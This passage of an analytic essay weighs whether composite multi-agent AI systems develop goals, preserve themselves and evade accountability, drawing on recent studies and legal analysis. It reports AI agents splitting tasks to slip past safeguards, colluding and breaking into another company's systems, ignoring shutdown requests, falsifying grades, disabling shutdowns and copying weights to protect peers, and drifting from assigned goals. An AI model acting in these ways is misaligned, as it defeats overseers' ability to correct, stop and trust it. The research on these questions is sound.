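In one case, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. People chose the goal, and dividing the work kept the agents' safeguards from detecting it. In another case, agents in a security test pressured an outside software maintainer to accept malicious code, and some coordinated with agents from other runs of the test.

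The third case fits the critics' view best. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found a way to exchange messages, then broke into another company's systems to look for answers. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents adopted goals from one another, but the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

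Anderson offers two overlapping explanations. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may have been an agent in its own right with worse goals than its members. The evidence doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show how much difference the group made, because agents probably found the message channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat and, unlike the experiments, the incident has no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate. OpenAI had also relaxed the models' safeguards and turned off some monitoring for the test.

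### A new goal or weaker brakes

Critics can point out that Opus 4.1 teams moved toward profit and away from protecting people in all three of Shen and colleagues' settings. The gap also changed little across the 90 ways the researchers organized the consultancy. If a team keeps favoring profit when its structure changes, and its members would not do so alone, it seems reasonable to predict its behavior from a system-level goal.

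Skeptics can answer that the client supplied the business goal and the team only had weaker restraints on pursuing it. The safety lead's success supports them. A composite that was pursuing profit should look for a way around the lead, just as the purchasing system kept finding new ways to return to its largest supplier. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report any team doing this. But each of their teams delivered one program and then stopped, so it had little opportunity to adapt to a safeguard.

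Weaker brakes don't fully explain why teams in the sepsis results were more likely than single agents to sacrifice the safety goal, because the coders received both the safety goal and the cost goal. One possible reason is that a coder can build a spending limit into one part of the program, while missed patients show up only when someone runs the whole program. If so, teams might fail at whichever goal requires testing the whole program, whether it concerns money or safety.

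Researchers could test this by reversing the roles, giving one coder a simple rule that protects patients and making the cost visible only when the whole program runs. If teams then overspent more than single agents, the original gap probably came from the way the work was divided. If the teams still saved money at the patients' expense, the critics would have much better evidence of a goal that belongs to the team. Either result would worry researchers who think harm matters more than goals, because a hospital that used the original program would miss the same patients in both cases.

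## Whether composites keep their goals and protect themselves

A team that disbands after delivering one program doesn't last long enough to show whether it would keep its goal or resist a change. Skeptics expect composites to do neither, because components with bounded tasks have no reason to preserve a goal or stay switched on.

### Tropism and will

Drexler accepts that something like self-preservation will appear in systems of AI services. He calls it a tropism, the biologists' word for a plant's growth toward light, and traces it to "local functional incentives". It doesn't require any component to plan for its own survival. A self-driving car avoids wrecking itself because a wrecked car provides no service. Software stays in use because it is useful. Security programs keep intruders from altering it but let its owners upgrade or replace it.

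In Drexler's sense, an agent has a will if it pursues an overarching goal and plans how to protect that goal. He thinks that ascribing a will to a whole society's AI services is like ascribing one to an economy or an ecosystem, which can be useful but doesn't make them agents. He also rejects as circular the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into a willful agent for its own protection, since only a willful agent would make that plan. This answers one version of the critics' argument, but not the version in which competition or a developer creates the willful agent.

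Selection alone can leave an organization with systems that are hard to remove. A large manufacturer might have 100 purchasing systems, half of which happen to keep their records in a format that no other software can read. Each year, the managers replace half of the remaining systems that use ordinary formats, but only a tenth of the others, because converting their records is a nuisance. After three years, about 6 of the systems with ordinary formats and 36 of the others are still running. Most of the surviving systems are hard to replace, although none of them did anything to cause this.

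The obstacles to switching off one of these systems at least don't change in response to the attempt. The managers can spend a month converting the records, and the system will do nothing about it. A system with a goal of staying on might react to the preparations. This difference matters most when a shutdown takes time, when many people have to know about it beforehand, or when the first attempt fails. It matters least when a shutdown would be too disruptive anyway. If the factory can't run for a day without its purchasing system, the managers may leave the system on whether or not any part of it has a goal of staying on.

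### Replacing every component

Replacing each component in turn can test whether a system's overall direction persists. In the purchasing system that drifts toward its largest supplier, the company could swap the forecaster, negotiator, checker and planner for different models while keeping the instructions and scoring the same. If the drift stops after one swap, it depended on that component. If it continues after all four, it must come from something else, such as the scoring rules, the supplier's price list or the system's records. Repeating the test with the records erased would show how much they contribute.

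A system's records may shape its behavior a lot, so a company that replaces a model but keeps its memory may change the system less than it expects. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated social networks of 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself. They then gave twenty agents either the persona or the memories of one strongly authoritarian agent. On a set of personality tests, both changes moved the recipients about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent, and memories moved them slightly farther than the persona did. However, all twenty transplants used the same donor and the same underlying model, and the tests measured personality, not goals.

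How much passes from one model to the next also depends on the form of the record. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had six models play 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, while in another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. The agents using notes missed between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its experience. In the games where this loss was largest, new agents that received the complete record did about as well as the agent that had played the rounds itself.

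The notes were better at preserving conclusions than at helping writers reach them. For the two strongest models, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next almost 90% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time. Writers repeated false statements far more often than they corrected them. A composite's direction could persist in a similar way. For example, a note that the largest supplier is the safest choice might remain after the model that wrote it has been replaced and the delivery problems that made it true have ended.

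### Organizations that outlast their members

Human organizations are a familiar example of groups that survive the replacement of every member. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US government organizations from 1923 still existed in 1973. But he didn't count organizations that began and ended between those dates. David Lewis later found that most federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997.

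An organization can also survive by giving up its goal. The March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. Once vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States, it turned to birth defects. A replacement test on its staff would have shown that the organization could last, but anyone who predicted its behavior from its original goal would have expected it to close.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in other ways. Employees have salaries and careers that depend on the organization, and they often join because they already share its aims. A newly installed model has no career to protect, though if it is a copy of its predecessor, it starts with the same dispositions. People may also be better at passing on knowledge. Liu modeled the experiment on a 2021 study in which chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games about as well as individuals with unlimited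 attempts. The chains of AI agents fell well short of that, but they played different games, many of which took more than one round to work out.

### Goals that drift

A composite might also lose the goal people gave it. Researchers call this goal drift and have mostly studied it in single agents. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received arguments for the other goal in news articles and emails, but no instruction to change. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete drift, four models with a plain instruction to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every model.

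Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. They then had the newer models take over a fund that an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

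This is the published experiment closest to the replacement test. When a different model continued from the same record, it often kept going in the wrong direction. However, most models recovered when Menon and colleagues tried the same thing in a simulated emergency room, where the decisions were simpler. Some of the apparent drift in the trading test came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that its budget included the stocks it already held.

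Both sides can use these results. An agent that loses its assigned goal under mild pressure doesn't fit the classic description of a relentless optimizer, but an agent that adopts its predecessor's mistakes could help a composite keep going in a direction that nobody chose.

There is much less evidence from actual composites. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of 12 behaviors for tracking drift in multi-agent systems. It gives the hypothetical example of an orchestrator that gradually comes to favor some of its subagents over hundreds of interactions, which would be similar to the purchasing system's drift. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that simulated populations of agents used shared artifacts to encode norms and build institutions. Written norms could in principle outlast the agents that wrote them.

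### Announcing a new purpose

A composite can keep its goals without protecting itself from change. The company could test for self-protection by announcing that from next quarter no supplier may receive more than 40% of its orders, then watching whether anything works against the change. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives a reason to expect no resistance. In the kind of system Drexler recommends, the plans include plans for revising plans, so adopting a new purpose is part of normal operation.

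A slow response wouldn't prove him wrong. If the largest supplier now gets 60% of the orders, its share might fall gradually as old contracts run out. It would be more worrying if the planner signed a three-year contract with that supplier the week before the rule took effect, or if the forecaster's reports on rival suppliers suddenly became gloomier. The company could compare the system with a copy that received the new rule without warning. If the system that was warned committed more heavily to the largest supplier, the announcement caused the difference.

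Even that could have an innocent explanation, since a sensible buyer might stock up before any disruption. The company would therefore also need to announce an equally disruptive rule that did not affect the largest supplier. Resistance would occur only when the announced rule threatened the drift.

Menon and colleagues ran a simpler version on single agents. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 rounds, they rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the reasoning version of Sonnet mostly switched. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that didn't switch had overlooked the new instructions or disregarded them. The agents also received messages arguing for profits after the change, which gave them another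 reason to keep the old goal.

In a related experiment, agents had instructions from the start to pursue low emissions first and profits later. Several models that had taken over from GPT-4o-mini invested new money in profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks already in the fund. This looks more like habit than resistance, because the agents pursued the profit goal whenever they had new money to invest.

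### Agents told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accept the most drastic change of purpose, being switched off. It inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The agents could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any of the three, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

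Many of these failures have explanations other than a wish to survive. Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, which suggests that agents often doubt whether a request is genuine. Such doubts are reasonable in a composite, where any component could shut down another that obeys every message telling it to stop. In about a fifth of the failures in developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing. In other failures, agents said they wanted to finish the task, sometimes after confirming the signature. Agents were most compliant when the message said that the team had canceled the task, which is what one would expect if they had been continuing in order to finish it.

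Even if single agents rarely ignore shutdown requests, the chance that at least one does so can be much higher in a composite. If an operator had to stop four components separately, and each independently ignored 3.6% of requests, at least one would keep running in about 14% of shutdown attempts. But the software that connects the components can usually stop them all at once by no longer calling them, whatever they reply.

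Biyani and colleagues point out that their test covers only the response to a request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals that people had assigned, and agents might resist more to protect goals acquired in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by contrast, argues that the assumptions behind predictions of resistance need more defense before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe.

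### Models that protect other models

A component of a composite might protect other components even if it doesn't protect itself. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported such behavior in 2026, and *Peer preservation in LLMs* describes an independent replication with five models. In some scenarios, a model graded another agent's work and had information that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model was also shown a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

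The replication counted four outcomes: false grades, disabled shutdowns, unauthorized copies of weights, and honest behavior only when observed. Models favored the other agent even after a bad working relationship, and more so after a good one. The size of the effect is less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original study's, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. In a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the rates of the four outcomes totaled 15% to 18% at each stage of training. Copying weights became rarer during training, while behaving honestly only when observed became more common.

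When the replication replaced the other agent with a human employee who might be fired, models protected the human about as much, so loyalty among AIs is probably not the explanation. The models may be reluctant to harm a colleague. Some Claude models openly refused the task as unethical, which at least lets people know they object.

Unclear instructions don't explain all of the misbehavior either. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged a conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification. Role-play is harder to rule out, because a trusted colleague under threat is a familiar story, and a model might continue it without any lasting concern for the colleague. The replication measured how often models protected others but did not identify the cause.

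Whatever the cause, protecting a component is different from protecting a system-level goal, and the two can conflict. If the company installs a new negotiator that starts buying from rival suppliers, a checker that protects its colleagues will give the new negotiator good grades. The drift toward the largest supplier may then end. A composite that protected the drift would instead grade the negotiator harshly until the company removed it.

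No published experiment seems to have measured this second kind of protection, in which a composite defends a direction that none of its components represents. Researchers have counted what a model does for its own task or for another agent. The closest evidence is inherited drift, which shows that a direction can survive a change of model but not that anything acts to preserve it.

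## Whether incoherent systems are harder to predict, correct and hold to account

If composites stay incoherent, they will have no lasting system-level goal to defend. Skeptics would count this as an advantage, because people could change such a system without the system resisting. But the lack of a goal could also make it harder to predict what the system will do, find out what went wrong and decide who is responsible.

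### Predicting a system without a goal

Knowing an agent's goal lets people predict its behavior in untested situations. If a manufacturer's unified purchasing agent aims to minimize the cost of steel over ten years, the manufacturer can expect it to buy the rights to the mill's spare capacity, stock up before a price rise, and perhaps resist being replaced. The manufacturer may not foresee how the agent will do these things, just as someone playing chess against a much stronger program can predict that they will lose but not the program's next move.

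This only works if people know the goal. If an agent behaves well only in tests, people's predictions will be wrong in the cases that matter most.

An incoherent system can still be predictable on average. If 2% of the purchasing system's orders go wrong for unrelated reasons, about 200 of the next 10,000 will be wrong, and the number will usually be between 170 and 230. The manufacturer can budget for the returns without knowing which orders they will be. But the budget is unreliable if the mistakes share a cause, as mistakes by copies of one model often do. An average also doesn't help much if one bad order could bankrupt the company.

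An error rate measured on one design may also be a poor guide to another. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave AI systems harmful requests in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a programming environment. They kept the requests the same and changed only the agents' roles, communication structure and memory, which was enough to shift the same model from refusing to complying. Most team designs were more vulnerable than a single agent, though no design was safest in every setting. Among designs that did ordinary work about equally well, the success rate of harmful requests differed by a factor of up to 3.8.

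The main experiments used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models mostly refused whatever the design. The study also covered only misuse by a malicious user. Still, it shows that testing a model alone may not predict what a composite of copies will do. If results don't carry over between designs, a company choosing among three divisions of roles, three communication structures and three memory settings would have 27 designs to test. Testing them all with four models on three kinds of work would take 324 rounds, and each new model would add 81.

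Skeptics can reply that a composite gives engineers more to inspect. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In the purchasing system, the negotiator would fill in the supplier, price, tonnage, delivery date and certificate number. Ordinary software could reject a form with an empty field, and an engineer could test the checker on 1,000 forms with known correct answers. A unified agent performs the same steps internally and produces no form to check.

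This makes components easier to predict, but agents that pass tests individually can still fail when combined. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to test the whole system in a controlled environment, starting with few agents and limited powers, and to introduce faults such as late replies or contradictory data. They acknowledge that such tests are expensive, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added agent and the same starting point can lead to different results. The agents may also change after the test.

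Many AI agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible activities they can't list. Reid and colleagues say the usual solution is to restrict the system until assessors can list them. The restricted systems look much like Drexler's bounded services, though companies restrict them to get approval, not because they fear that AI will seek power.

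### Correcting a component or an interaction

Some faults in a composite are easy to correct. Suppose the factory needs 100 tons of steel, but the forecaster counts one customer's order twice and predicts 130. The negotiator gets a price for 130 tons and the planner orders 130. When the company replaces the forecaster, no component tries to prevent the change, and the next order is right.

But the company first has to find the fault, which began before the order where it showed up. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the task. Here that is the forecast, because it came before the planner's order, though correcting the order would also have worked. Their method traces backward which information each step used, picks up to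 four steps as possible causes, and has a language model judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. On two sets of failed tasks, it identified the right step more often than the best earlier methods, by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points.

When a multi-agent system fails, there may be no single correct step to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In and colleagues had three experts label the faulty steps in 289 records of multi-agent work. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The researchers conclude that a failure can have several valid explanations.

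Correction is harder when the fault lies in how the components interact. The purchasing system's drift toward its largest supplier could come from the combined effect of several scoring rules, without any system-level goal. Suppose the planner ranks suppliers by points. The largest supplier gains 3 points from how the company scores discounts, 2 from its tidy paperwork and 2 from its long delivery record, while its best rival gains 1 point for lower prices. Removing any one of the largest supplier's three advantages would still leave it ahead.

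| What the company repairs | Largest supplier's lead over the rival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 points |
| Any one of the three advantages | 3 or 4 points |
| Any two | 1 or 2 points |
| All three | −1 point |

An engineer who tried the repairs one at a time, undoing each before the next, would conclude that no component was at fault. There would be no decisive error by Liao and colleagues' definition. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", where harm comes from many individually reasonable actions. A manager might think the system was defending its favorite supplier, when each repair was just too small.

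Repairing one part can also expose a fault in another. Suppose the forecaster always predicts 25% too much, and an engineer long ago set the planner to order only 80% of the forecast. When the factory needs 100 tons, the forecaster predicts 125, the planner orders 100, and nobody notices either fault. If the company then installs an accurate forecaster, it predicts 100 tons, the planner orders 80, and the factory runs short. The new forecaster would still pass every test run on it alone. Joint training could create many such pairs of errors that no engineer has recorded. No published study seems to have measured how often repairs to real composites cause this problem.

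A correction sometimes fails to reach the component it is meant for. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with permission to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, its owner realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the owner has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check their authority again before committing and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

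If a company shuts down an orchestrator, the agents it started may keep running, even though none of the components is trying to survive. This is a fairly ordinary engineering problem. The orchestrator can pass on the shutdown order, and the company can give every agent a time limit in case it doesn't.

### Responsibility gaps

People have long had trouble assigning responsibility within organizations. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

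A formal version of the problem starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define an agent as responsible if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single agent is responsible.

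Suppose the purchasing panel's three models vote at the same time, and all three approve an order from an uncertified supplier. If one had voted no, the order would still have passed by two votes to one. There is a gap in responsibility because no single model could have prevented the order.

Giving each model a veto closes this gap, because each could then have stopped the order, but it opens another. If one model vetoes an order that the factory badly needs, no model is responsible on this definition. The other two couldn't override the veto, and the model that used it couldn't have guaranteed approval while the others also had vetoes. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the American rule that two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile. The president and both officers are responsible if the missile launches, but nobody is responsible if it doesn't. For a company that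 fears bad orders more than missed ones, a gap in responsibility for missed orders is better than a gap in responsibility for bad ones.

Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see the earlier choices has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that it always reaches a point where one agent can settle the matter either way. Their example is a dean who may decide a question or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided otherwise. By the same reasoning, a head of purchasing who could decide every order but hands them all to the panel is still responsible for them.

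So a composite can avoid responsibility gaps if a person, rather than any AI component, has the final say. This fits Drexler's proposal that people keep the important decisions. But the person needs to know enough to use that power. Someone who receives 1,000 orders a day could reject them all, but may have no way to stop the bad ones while keeping the factory supplied. Naumov and Tao accept that it would be unfair to blame someone who didn't know how to prevent an outcome, and their simple equivalence no longer holds when agents lack information.

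A less demanding definition of responsibility removes some gaps but leaves others. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) hold people responsible if they contributed to an outcome and could have made their contribution less likely. Each model that approved the uncertified supplier would then be responsible, if a model can bear responsibility at all. But if, for example, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and one guesses the station while the other guesses the café, neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a better guess available.

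Braham and van Hees also consider fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between three candidates: Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for hiring a man but not for hiring a social choice theorist.

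Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure that can never produce a gap or fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome. Groups that want to share power therefore have to risk one or the other. Braham and van Hees would rather risk fragmentation, because a gap could let managers escape blame for disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. The theorem shows that some combination of choices leads to a gap or fragmentation, but not that this happens often. They think gaps are rare in committees and that even the discursive dilemma need not produce one, since members could vote strategically.

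The 2025 paper *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* proves that only elected dictatorships always avoid outcomes for which several agents are responsible at once.

Having the components decide in a fixed sequence can help, but doesn't always close the responsibility gap. Suppose an order the factory needs must pass the checker and then the planner. If the checker approves it and the planner refuses, the planner is responsible for the shortage. If the checker rejects it, neither is responsible, because the planner can do nothing and the checker couldn't have guaranteed the order when the planner might have refused it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes the same gap in US states where a death-row prisoner needs both a clemency board and the governor to agree to clemency.

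Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to deal with such cases. If the checker had approved the order, the planner would have been responsible for any refusal, so the checker is responsible for the gap. They call this kind of responsibility second-order, and compare the case to a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. Otherwise, the chair is responsible for there being no reviewer to blame.

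Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and can see the earlier choices, someone is always responsible at order n or below. With three components, three orders of responsibility are always enough. But determining whether fewer would be enough is computationally very hard in general, and the components of a real composite system usually act many times. A court would also probably not accept third-order responsibility as a reason to hold anyone liable.

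### Liability when agents come from different companies

Courts can't usefully fine a forecaster, so in practice the people and companies behind the components are responsible, and there may be many of them. Suppose the manufacturer uses an orchestrator from company X, which uses a negotiating agent from company Y, which calls a certificate checker from company Z. The system buys weak bolts, a machine fails, and a worker is injured.

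AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the law is written as if only one AI system were involved and doesn't make clear how it applies when several companies' systems interact.

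She finds similar problems in older legal doctrines. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose other agents while it works. Holding an employer liable for an employee's actions requires someone who authorized those actions, and perhaps nobody authorized this combination of agents. A court could divide the blame among X, Y and Z only if it knew what passed between their agents, and often no one has kept a record.

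The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to companies that provide AI models and to those that provide or use AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that makers of the tools agents rely on often fall outside these categories, so their duties depend mainly on contracts. Providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system, which is hard when the evidence is spread across several companies. Citizens cannot sue under the Act, though they can sue under other EU laws.

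One of those laws, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, may help the injured worker more. It covers software and AI and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. According to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*, the directive gives claimants rights to see evidence and lets courts presume in some circumstances that a product was defective or caused the harm. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that companies in an AI supply chain can be jointly and severally liable. If X, Y and Z were all liable for the same €90,000, the worker could collect the whole amount from X, which would then have to recover the others' shares.

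This shifts the problem of many hands from the victim to the companies but doesn't solve it. The companies would still need evidence to divide the compensation among themselves, and courts have yet to apply the rules to a composite system.

Several proposals would create that evidence. Anita Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions. The company couldn't later disown a signed record, though the record could still be false. Good records would often reveal a decisive error, but in the case of the three scoring advantages, a complete record would show only a series of reasonable steps. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts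 that a chain of responsibility among many agents may not have a single end, and that judges may have to settle on a compromise.

The alternative is to decide in advance who will answer for the system. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named owner and assigning accountability to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approved it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a public register of agents, and a scheme that assigns harm with no single cause to a responsible person without identifying a cause. Anita Srinivasan suggests that courts could presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise.

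That presumption makes sense if the orchestrator chooses the other agents, since its developer can exclude those with poor records or no insurance. But the presumption also gives the developer a reason to stop using other companies' agents and build everything itself. Liability law could then encourage the integration that Drexler's critics expect competition to produce.

### Comparison with a unified agent

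A unified agent with a known goal is easier to predict than an incoherent system made of many parts, especially in new situations. If people are wrong about the agent's goal, the incoherent system may be safer to rely on, because its failures are more likely to show up in ordinary use. Nobody can yet identify an advanced AI's goals reliably enough to be sure that it is a unified agent with the goal they think it has.

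Whether a composite system is easier to correct than a unified agent depends on whether the unified agent resists correction. If it doesn't, developers can retrain one system without having to search for faults between components. If it does, even a well-understood fault may be impossible to fix. The manufacturer might spend months finding the three scoring advantages in its composite purchasing system, but the system wouldn't hide them or add a fourth.

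It is easier to hold someone accountable for what a unified agent does, because a complete record of its actions usually shows what happened and fewer companies are involved. But accountability works mostly through compensation after the harm and the wish to avoid paying it, so it helps a lot when a machine injures a worker but very little when an AI does damage that nobody can repair. For everyday harms, an incoherent composite could well leave people worse off than a unified agent that accepts correction. The case for preferring the composite rests on rarer and larger harms, where being able to stop the system matters more than knowing whom to blame.
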